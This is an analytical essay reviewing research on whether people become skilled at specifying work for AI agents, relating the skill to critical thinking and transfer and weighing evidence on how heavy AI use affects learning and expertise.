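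It's less clear that anyone became more skilled. Jahani and colleagues' own mathematical model explains the result by effort. In it, the quality of the picture is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort she puts into her prompts. Skill stays fixed, and a better model changes only how much effort is worth making. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount is

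x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Jahani and colleagues write that x* rises as the model improves, but by this formula it does so only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. Beyond that point, a better model lets the user reach a good result with less effort. Someone who writes long prompts today may therefore be responding sensibly to the current model without having learned anything that will help with the next one.

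The experiment lasted a single session and didn't test people later on a different picture. Its feedback was also unusually clear, since anyone can see that a generated dog faces the wrong way. A chatbot's failure to ask a follow-up question is easier to miss, because its answer may still be pleasant. People who practise on reports or software will often get similarly unclear feedback.

### Whether experienced users have learned

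Experienced users of AI get better results, but this could be because people who do badly stop using it. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of conversations with its model Claude, and had Claude itself judge whether each one had succeeded. The success rate was about 5 percentage points higher for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the country, the model and the purpose of the conversation.

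A gap of this size can appear even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. After six months, three quarters of the first half are still using Claude, but only a quarter of the second half. The average among those who remain is

(0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60%) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 75%

That is a rise of 5 points, although no individual has improved. Comparing people on the same task doesn't remove this problem, because the better users may be better at every task. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in technical background. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. To separate these explanations from learning, it would need to follow the same people from their first weeks, including those who leave, preferably with similar tasks and the same model.

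*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) offers a starting point for such work. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 and records which of 11 behaviours users showed, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. In the 86% of conversations where users built on earlier answers, they showed an average of 2.67 other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest.

Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation to develop fluency. But a longer conversation also gives people more chances to display each behaviour, so the link between iteration and fluency doesn't show that iterating teaches them anything. When a conversation produced an output such as code or a document, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal but 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. If they overlook what is missing from a polished result, they lose a chance to learn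 what they forgot to ask for.

Students' accounts of their progress vary widely. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, surveyed 313 university students in China. About 34% said their skills with AI had improved quickly and then levelled off, 28% described steady improvement, and 21% said they had improved slowly at first and faster later. Students found it harder to improve at evaluating AI output than at other skills. Fan and Liu didn't measure performance, and some of the students they interviewed attributed part of their improvement to better AI tools.

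Thorgeirsson and colleagues did measure performance, and they also asked their 100 students how often they used AI models. Students who used them more did somewhat worse at building web applications by prompting (r = −0.26) and wrote worse essays (r = −0.28). This analysis was unplanned and relied on self-reported habits, and weaker writers may simply turn to AI more often. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent use is enough to build the skill.

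### Who starts out ahead

In Tran and colleagues' trial, students who started with more programming experience did better on the prompting problems. An extra standard deviation of experience went with 0.56 more problems solved out of eight, slightly less than the estimated effect of the lesson.

To study how writing skill might help, Thorgeirsson and colleagues had a grader score the students' prompts for coherence and clear instructions without knowing their other results. Better essay writers tended to write better prompts, and students with better prompts tended to build better applications (r = 0.48). Prompt quality accounted for about half of the link between writing skill and success. This fits the idea that good writers do well partly because they explain what they want more clearly.

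After the researchers adjusted for general cognitive skills, the link between writing and success was weaker and statistically uncertain (r = 0.19, p = 0.066), but the link between computer science achievement and success remained. Neither result shows that a course in writing or computer science would improve someone's prompts, because the study compared skills students already had and did not test the effect of teaching them.

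Knowing the subject of the task may matter more than a background in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Its strictest measure of success required firm evidence, such as passing tests or an explicit statement from the user that the work was right. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs met this standard, compared with 29% of those by people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic notes that managers may just be more likely to confirm success.

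Expertise in the particular task made a bigger difference. Users whom Claude rated as novices met the strict standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for those it rated as intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, and everyone else 5 to 7% of the time. Most of the benefit came with moderate expertise, so directing an agent well may require a working knowledge of the subject but not mastery.

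But Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and what they asked it to verify. One of Anthropic's example experts is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and notices when it mishandles a month-end case. She earns the rating by specifying and checking the work, so the comparison can't separate the value of knowing accounting from the value of knowing how to say what the script must do.

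## Whether specifying is part of critical thinking, and how far it transfers

The accountant in Anthropic's example has to know accounting, but she also has to ask what her instructions leave open and in which month her rules might fail. Teachers usually call this questioning *critical thinking*, and they have argued for decades about what it includes and whether a course can improve it. If specifying is part of it, people who want to teach specifying can start from the research on critical thinking.

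Facione (1990), in *Critical Thinking*, reported the conclusions of 46 experts, about half of them philosophers, who exchanged anonymous arguments over six rounds. They defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that leads people to interpret, analyse and evaluate what they are considering, draw conclusions from it, and explain the grounds for their judgment. The six core skills they listed are interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation, and self-regulation, which means checking and correcting one's own reasoning.

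The philosopher Robert Ennis puts more weight on action. In *The Nature of Critical Thinking*, Ennis (2011) defines critical thinking as "reasonable and reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do". He separates abilities from *dispositions*, which are habits such as looking for alternatives and being as precise as the situation requires. For example, a manager may be able to explain what she means by "soon" but not be in the habit of doing so. Nearly two thirds of Facione's experts thought attitudes belonged in the definition, and about a third thought they didn't.

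### A vague request, part by part

Suppose the manager of a small library asks an AI agent to "make a fair Saturday rota for next month". The month has four Saturdays, and two of her four staff work on each. Ruth and Sam work 36 hours a week, while Joan and Lee work 12. Six different pairs could work each Saturday, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible rotas. The word "fair" is the only part of her request that rules any of them out.

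| Part of specifying | Her question about the rota | Where it appears in the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the question | What does "fair" mean here? | Facione lists clarifying meaning, and Ennis lists asking "What do you mean by…?" |
| Exposing assumptions | Can any two of the staff run the library? | Both list finding unstated assumptions |
| Foreseeing counterexamples | Could a rota look fair and still be wrong? | Ennis lists asking about near misses and apparent counterexamples |
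| Setting criteria | How will she judge the rota? | Ennis lists formulating criteria for judging possible answers |
| Knowing her own goals | What matters most on the day of the book sale? | Both cover part of it |
| Modelling the reader | What doesn't the agent know about the library? | Ennis lists it as an "auxiliary" ability |

The agent might take "fair" to mean that everyone works two Saturdays, which leaves 90 rotas. When the manager looks for near misses, she finds two problems. Joan and Lee would work as many Saturdays as colleagues with three times their hours. Only Ruth and Sam know how to lock up, but 54 of the 90 rotas put Joan and Lee on together at least once. She decides that Ruth and Sam should work three Saturdays each, and Joan and Lee one each. None of the 90 rotas does this, so if she had written "equal" instead of "fair", her request would have been clearer but every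 resulting rota would still have been wrong.

The lists are less helpful about how the manager finds out what she wants. The last Saturday is the annual book sale. Ruth worked it last year and deserves the day off, but she is the fastest at the till. Ennis includes weighing alternatives in a value judgment, which helps the manager once she knows how much she cares about fairness to Ruth and speed at the till. Facione's list includes reflecting on one's motives and values, but as a check for bias, not as a way to discover a preference. The manager may not realise how much she dislikes long queues until she sees a rota without Ruth on it.

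Working out what the reader knows also fits less well into critical thinking. Anyone who has worked at the library knows who can lock up, but the agent doesn't, and the manager has to notice that. Ennis says that sensitivity to other people's level of knowledge is very helpful but isn't part of critical thinking. Facione's panel came closer to including it, because it counted finding an example that helps explain something to someone as interpretation. But one of the panel's experts on assessment objected that interpretation belongs to communication.

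After working through these questions, the manager might write:

> Make a desk rota for the four Saturdays next month, with two people on each. At least one of them must be Ruth or Sam, because nobody else can lock up. Ruth and Sam each work three Saturdays, and Joan and Lee one each, in proportion to their hours. Ruth has the last Saturday off, because she worked last year's book sale. Nobody works on a date in the attached leave list. If no rota meets all these conditions, tell me which ones conflict instead of dropping any.

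If nobody has booked leave, exactly six rotas meet these conditions.

Critical thinking also includes work that she can leave to the agent. Facione's examples include breaking a complicated assignment into manageable tasks and developing several plans for reaching a goal, both of which concern how to do the work. A good critical thinker could therefore write a page of steps and forget to mention locking up.

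### Three positions

Many parts of specifying are on the lists of critical thinking skills, which is an argument for seeing it as critical thinking applied to a request. Facione's panel would probably have agreed with that view, since it named programming computers and managing an office among the activities in which people can use these skills.

But people can specify work without thinking critically. The psychologist Daniel Willingham counts thinking as critical only if it is new to the thinker, self-directed and effective (*How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, American Educator, 2020). If the library manager reuses her request three months later with new dates, she has specified the rota well, but she did it mostly from memory, so little of her thinking was new.

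A second position is that specifying is mainly communication or subject knowledge. On this view, the manager knows about the locking up because she runs the library, not because she reasons well. Thorgeirsson and colleagues' study gives some support to the communication half, since better writers tended to write better prompts and build better applications. However, clear thinking can also produce a clear prompt.

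Specifying might also be a separate skill that shares parts with both. Someone could reason well, write well and know the library thoroughly, yet never consider how her request would read to a stranger. Newton's tappers knew their songs but couldn't imagine hearing the taps without the tune.

A study could separate these positions if each participant wrote specifications in several unrelated subjects and also took tests of critical thinking, writing and knowledge of each subject. The researchers could then model each specification's score as

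score = a + b × critical thinking + c × writing + d × subject knowledge + u + noise

Here u is whatever else makes a person better or worse at specifying in every subject, after accounting for critical thinking, communication and expertise. If specifying is applied critical thinking, b should be large and u should hardly vary between people. If it is communication or expertise, c or d should be large instead. If it is a separate skill, u should vary a lot between people.

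A poor test of critical thinking would make the result hard to interpret, because whatever the test missed would be included in u. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign people to lessons in critical thinking, writing, the subject or specifying, and then have everyone specify the same unfamiliar job. Nobody seems to have done this. Ma and colleagues' 40-minute training improved people's requirements without teaching them a profession, which is evidence against the idea that only expertise matters. But the training may have improved critical thinking rather than a separate skill, since short courses can improve critical thinking too.

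### Whether critical thinking can be taught

Experiments on teaching critical thinking go back a long way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, Edward Glaser showed in 1941 that teaching could improve it in high school students. The largest synthesis of later work is a *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of others, by Abrami and colleagues (2015). Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a review for teachers, summarises it. From 341 results of the best quality, Abrami and colleagues calculated an average effect of g = 0.30, where

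g = (average score of the taught group − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen student from the taught group would outscore one from the comparison group a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the teaching did nothing. The results also varied a lot. In 80 of the 341, the taught group did worse than the comparison group, and Abrami and colleagues couldn't fully explain why.

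Realistic problems, discussion, and mentoring by someone more expert all helped. Courses that used more of all three than their comparison groups had an average effect of 0.57, though this came from only 19 results. The average for role-play was 0.61, from only five results. Discussion worked when a teacher asked questions or led the group. Longer courses had no clear advantage over courses of two days or less.

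In one of the studies that Clearing House Unterricht describes, students learned something close to specifying. Kaberman and Dori (2009) worked with more than 900 chemistry students in their last year of school. All took the same series of computer-based lessons, but some first learned a system for sorting questions into types and building more complex ones. They then examined claims such as the benefits of a chocolate diet. The training had a very large effect on their ability to ask complex, critical questions. The library manager also needed to ask questions, but about her own request rather than somebody else's claim.

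Teaching critical thinking across a whole curriculum may achieve less. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that students' critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education, but that curriculum-wide efforts don't necessarily add to that gain in the long term.

### Near and far transfer

A course in specifying is useful only if people can apply it to jobs the course didn't cover. *Transfer* means using a skill learned on one kind of task for a different kind. It is *near* when the new task closely resembles the old one and *far* when it doesn't. Learning and the Brain's *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking* gives an example of near transfer, in which college students took a course on four reasoning errors and then looked for the same errors in new problems with a very similar structure. Going from describing Tetris to describing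 Connect 4 is also near transfer, while going from Tetris to the library rota would be far transfer.

Willingham argues that far transfer is rare, partly because people don't notice when something they know applies. In a classic experiment, researchers asked participants how to destroy a tumour with a ray that also damages healthy tissue. Some had just read about rebels attacking a fortress, a problem with the same solution, but they still couldn't solve the medical one. When the researchers mentioned that the story might help, nearly everyone solved it.

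Another reason is that applying a general rule often takes specialist knowledge. The rule that a control group should match the experimental group is easy to learn, but a researcher has to know the subject to apply it, because nobody can match the groups on every characteristic and she must decide which ones matter. Likewise, the advice to look for unstated assumptions helps the library manager only if she knows who can lock up. Experts also do worse just outside their own fields. Willingham cites evidence that neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly and that technical writers can't write newspaper articles. The second finding suggests that someone who writes clearly in one job won't necessarily write clear instructions in another.

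Abrami and colleagues' results partly support him. The average effect was 0.57 on tests of critical thinking within a subject and 0.30 on general tests. But teachers or researchers wrote many of the subject tests, and the average for standardised ones was 0.40. The effect on general tests was above zero, so the teaching had some use outside the subject, although a general test at the end of a course can still resemble what students practised.

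Learning to program may produce some far transfer. A recent meta-analysis that Willingham discusses found that it modestly improved reasoning and mathematics, but not literacy. If that is right, programming may help people find a contradiction in a specification more than it helps them explain the contradiction.

Willingham describes two techniques that make transfer more likely. In the first, students compare two solved problems that look different but have the same structure. Business students compared a story about a shipping dispute with one about two friends' plans for a spring break trip. Two weeks later, they were more likely to use the same kind of contract in a new negotiation than students who had only read the stories. A course in specifying could compare "every Saturday has someone who can lock up" with "every file has a copy outside the office". Both require each group to contain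 at least one member of a particular kind, which people easily forget when they are thinking about totals.

The second technique is to label each step in a solution with its purpose. If Nicola can paint a house in 14 hours and Carole in 8, together they paint 1/14 + 1/8 = 11/56 of it per hour and finish in about 5.1 hours. A student who has only memorised the steps may get stuck if the owner has already painted a quarter of the house. If she knows that the addition gives the pair's speed, she can divide the remaining three quarters by 11/56 and get about 3.8 hours. Knowing a step's purpose helps her for the same reason it helps a soldier or an AI agent whose original plan no longer works.

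Willingham recommends at least three to five years of practice for skills that should last, within a subject and alongside the knowledge it requires. By his argument, accountants should learn to specify work by practising on accounts, and librarians by practising on rotas. A general course could still teach people a few questions to ask, but they might not think to ask them at work.

### Teaching children to describe things

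Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a simpler skill related to specifying in children. In a typical experiment, a child sees several objects and has to describe one so that a listener can pick it out. If she asks for "the blue one" when there is both a blue square and a blue triangle, she has underspecified her request. In another version, she has to explain the rules of a game to somebody who doesn't know them.

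Early researchers blamed children's failures on egocentrism, an inability to take the listener's point of view. *Training Referential Communication Skills* presents evidence against this. Preschool children change how they speak depending on whether the listener is an adult or a younger child, is blindfolded or can see, and is new to a game or knows it. So a child can adapt to her listener and still not notice that her words fit two objects. This suggests that modelling the reader and checking what else an instruction allows are partly separate abilities, at least in small children.

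Young children seem to find this checking hard. In Grigoroglou and Papafragou's *Interactive Contexts Increase Informativeness in Children's Referential Communication*, adults and children described one of two almost identical events to a passive listener. Adults included the detail that distinguished the event. Four- and five-year-olds mostly didn't, though the five-year-olds did somewhat better. As the title indicates, children gave more informative descriptions when the setting was interactive.

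Feedback can quickly teach preschoolers to make fuller requests. In experiments by Matthews and colleagues (2007, 2012), a child had to ask an adult for each picture missing from a book. The adult couldn't see the book and had several similar pictures to choose from. If the child asked only for "the rabbit", the adult replied "Which rabbit?" or, more specifically, "The rabbit dancing or the rabbit eating?" Children of every age in the studies soon improved.

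The children may only have learned to say more, whether or not the listener needed it. An easy check is to include a few sets with only one rabbit, where a child who has understood the point should just say "the rabbit". The children's task was also much easier than specifying work for an agent, because each child could see the picture she wanted.

### A semester with ChatGPT

Using AI might give people practice in critical thinking. Zahra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, tried this with 14 undergraduates in a statistics course in spring 2025. Each week, the students thought about a problem on their own, discussed it with ChatGPT, and then reported how their thinking had changed. The instructors had prompted ChatGPT to respond with Socratic questions, and they graded students on how well they used it.

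By the end of the semester, the students rated their knowledge of statistics higher on every item of a questionnaire. Their self-rated AI literacy rose significantly in eight of nine areas, or seven after correction for multiple comparisons. But their scores on the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, a standard test of reasoning, did not change significantly in any of its three parts. The average fell from the 44th to the 37th percentile for drawing conclusions, stayed at the 36th for evaluating arguments, and rose from the 33rd to about the 37th for recognising assumptions.

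With 14 students, the test could easily have missed a real improvement. If the course had the average effect that Abrami and colleagues found, 0.30, and students' scores before and after had a correlation of 0.5, a study of this size would have less than a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant gain. The true effect would have to be about 0.8 for that chance to reach 80%.

The lack of a comparison group makes both the gains and the flat scores hard to interpret. Students in a statistics course should feel more confident about statistics afterwards, with or without ChatGPT. Studies that only test one group before and after also tend to report bigger effects. Clearing House Unterricht's table of results for all the research Abrami and colleagues collected gives an average effect of 0.39 for such studies and 0.30 for true experiments. On the test where scores stayed flat,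 the students might have done worse without ChatGPT, or they might have been tired at the end of the semester and made less effort.

Zahra and colleagues treat their figures as descriptive and plan to include comparison groups in later work. They suggest several explanations for the flat scores, including that one semester is short and that most students used ChatGPT to confirm their answers. The chat logs support the second explanation. A typical request was "are all of my answers correct?", and few students asked questions that developed their own thinking.

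The logs are also better evidence about specifying than the test scores. Of the students' 442 messages, 97 asked for improvement in general terms and only 14 asked for a specific improvement. The mix of messages showed no consistent trend over seven assignments, so there is little sign that students learned to make more specific requests. The exact counts are uncertain because an AI model sorted the messages, and it agreed with human coders on 82% of a sample.

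### Whether existing tests would detect better specifying

Even a large study might miss an improvement in specifying if it relied on the Watson-Glaser test, in which people judge conclusions, arguments and assumptions that somebody else has written. They don't have to decide what they want or explain it to a reader who lacks their knowledge. The section on recognising assumptions comes closest to testing this skill, but spotting an assumption in someone else's paragraph is easier than noticing what you have left out of your own instructions.

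*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bari, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses an even narrower measure, a "critical thinking score" calculated from seven short logic and arithmetic puzzles. Willingham warns that even carefully written multiple-choice questions don't necessarily require critical thinking. When one researcher had good history students think aloud as they answered questions from a national test, they did little critical thinking and spent much of their effort gaming the questions. Willingham concludes that a proper assessment needs open answers and human markers, which makes it expensive.

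A test of specifying could keep the open answers but mark them more exactly. The library rota could be one question, with somebody playing the manager and answering the test-taker's questions. An examiner could count how many unacceptable rotas a specification allows and how many acceptable ones it excludes. If a test-taker only forbids Joan and Lee to work together, the specification allows 625 rotas, including all six acceptable ones and 619 unacceptable ones. Asking only for equal shares reduces the total to 90 but excludes all six acceptable rotas. To test far transfer, the examiner could ask a question about backup copies months later.

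## What heavy AI use does to the abilities that specifying rests on

Nobody seems to have measured how well people specify work before and after a long period of heavy AI use. Riva and colleagues, who last searched the literature in October 2026, list 21 empirical studies, none of which did this. Zahra and colleagues' study of a semester of ChatGPT use comes closest. The students' requests didn't become more specific, but the course had no comparison group.

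The other evidence is indirect and concerns abilities that specifying depends on: knowledge of the subject, judgment about results, and willingness to keep working at a problem. People disagree about how heavy AI use affects these abilities. Someone who hands jobs to an agent all day has to keep saying what she wants, so she might get better at it. But she also stops doing the work that taught her what to ask for. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani, a Wharton professor, worries that people who lean on AI won't build the skills they need to use it effectively.

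### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. As Anthropic describes the trial, 52 mostly junior software engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Trio helps a program juggle several tasks that each spend time waiting. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

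The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67% (p = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic calls it "17% lower". Using the assistant saved about two minutes on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. Anthropic suggests that people who coded by hand ran into more errors with Trio and learned from fixing them. Such errors can also teach people what to specify. A programmer who has watched one stalled task hold up a whole program knows to ask for a time limit.

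Results varied widely within the AI group:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
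| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the people without AI. But these groups are tiny. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

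In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a post on his software engineering blog, Goedecke notes that the study's assistant ran on GPT-4o, already an old model, and that half the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code. Excluding those participants, the AI users were 25% faster. He accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate, but argues that they may make up for it by completing more tasks.

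His argument is easy to put into numbers. Let v be what an AI user learns per task and n the number of tasks she completes in a given time, both as multiples of the figures for someone working by hand. She learns more overall if

vn > 1

If the quiz scores measure learning, v is 50/67, or about 0.75, so she has to complete a third more tasks to break even. Finishing in 23 minutes instead of 25 lets her complete only 9% more. If "25% faster" means each task takes a quarter less time, she completes a third more and just breaks even. This generously assumes that she learns as much from the tenth task as from the first. Goedecke doesn't claim to know that doing more tasks makes up the difference, and he suspects there is no substitute for working through code by hand.

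School students also learned less from practice with AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions.

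According to the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students did 48% better in practice with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor. When they later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had it. The hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. But although GPT Tutor more than doubled practice performance, it seems to have prepared students only about as well as their textbooks would have.

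The loss did not show in the practice scores. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, also finds that people's performance with AI overstates how well they later do without it. People who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may partly reflect who needed help.

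### Giving up sooner

AI may also affect how long people persist with a problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on 1,222 people recruited online, of whom 1,058 were included in the analysis. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". Liu and colleagues then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treat skipping a problem as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

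The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows what happened on the last three problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
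| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment came partly from how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. The analysis lost 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group. The second experiment screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to six but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

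In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had one. Both groups had practised without AI, so the difference must come from what sort of people they were, or from luck. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints, so their higher score doesn't establish that hints are harmless. The groups did, however, have similar scores on a short test at the start.

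Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. If that happens with specifying, it could do real damage, because thinking through unusual cases is slow and someone used to instant results may send off her first draft. But nobody has tested whether impatience with fractions carries over to writing requirements. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the effect might be gone an hour later.

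### When people learn more with AI

Using AI can also leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and about 70% of that group did. Everyone then took a test without AI.

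Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The AI group was more likely to break the rules during the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted to doing so reduces the gain on that test to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

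Both groups studied for about equally long, but the group with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At work, someone who finishes early usually starts the next job instead of reading more about the last one. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude from their results that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

The gain also seems to depend on what students did with the tool. Among the AI users, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% had it do the work. Those who had it do the work handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of the group without AI. A week later, writing unaided, they had no advantage. Students who had asked for explanations were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead on the test (p = 0.095). But that 9% was only about seven students, and they had chosen to use AI that way.

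*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates experiments that randomly assign access to AI from those that randomly assign how people use it. Shen and Tamkin's trial and the one by Contractor and Reyes assigned only access, so they can't establish whether the manner of use makes a difference. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did assign the manner of use, for example by telling a tutor to withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. In four of them, students steered towards doing their own thinking later scored higher on tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students given hints scored 0.18 higher than those given an ordinary chatbot. The other two showed no clear benefit. These experiments are better evidence than the table of programmers, because curiosity or ability can't explain who ended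 up in which group.

A carefully designed tutor can compete with good teaching. Riva and colleagues describe a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which 194 physics undergraduates took one lesson from an AI tutor and another in a class built around active exercises. They learned more from the tutor, in less time. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* adds that the students reported more engagement and motivation with the tutor. However, the trial covered two lessons in one course and tested students straight after each.

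In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 university students, ChatGPT improved essay scores but made no detectable difference to how much students learned or how well they could apply it elsewhere. Across the 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes pooled, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). So AI use doesn't generally stop people learning, at least in studies of this kind. But many of those studies used tutors with special restrictions rather than the chatbots most people have.

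### Offloading a task, or the practice it provides

*Cognitive offloading* means handing mental work to an outside aid. People did this with shopping lists and calculators long before AI, usually with good results. Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill.

The same request can be either one, depending on who makes it. The accountant in Anthropic's example, who had never used Python, could ask Claude to write a script and lose nothing she needed, because she already knew how to reconcile accounts and wasn't trying to become a programmer. Suppose a trainee accountant makes the same request before he has ever reconciled accounts by hand. He never comes across a payment that he recorded on 31 March and the bank processed on 1 April. A year later, he won't tell an agent how to treat such payments, because he doesn't know they occur. If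 his script has handled them correctly the whole time, he has had even less reason to find out.

This distinction accounts for much of the evidence. Students learn fractions by solving problems, so an assistant that supplies the answers removes the practice, while a tutor that gives hints leaves most of it in place. Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a similar mathematical model, in which a student learns from reading and from writing. An AI tutor makes each hour of reading more productive, but an AI that writes the essay takes away one of her reasons to do either. She learns more overall only if the first effect is larger.

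Riva and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. *Deskilling* is losing a skill one already has, and *never-skilling* is failing to acquire it. The trainee is at risk of never-skilling. His manager reconciled accounts by hand for ten years, so she is at risk only of deskilling.

### People who already have the skill

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced image-recognition software (not generative AI) that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others.

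The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

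But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

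A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
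| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse after using it than before. The trial could have missed a modest loss, since the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth.

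Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear after people stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had got used to searching less carefully but still knew how to find growths. But this recovery wouldn't help someone who uses AI every working day, because she never stops using it.

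Colonoscopy is also very different from specifying. It requires doctors to notice things on a screen, which is closer to checking a result than to stating what it should be.

Patent lawyers' work is closer to specifying, because they have to define an invention precisely in words. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms, some of whom had an AI drafting assistant. The assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. All the lawyers then marked up a document without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better on this task than senior lawyers who hadn't, but junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain.

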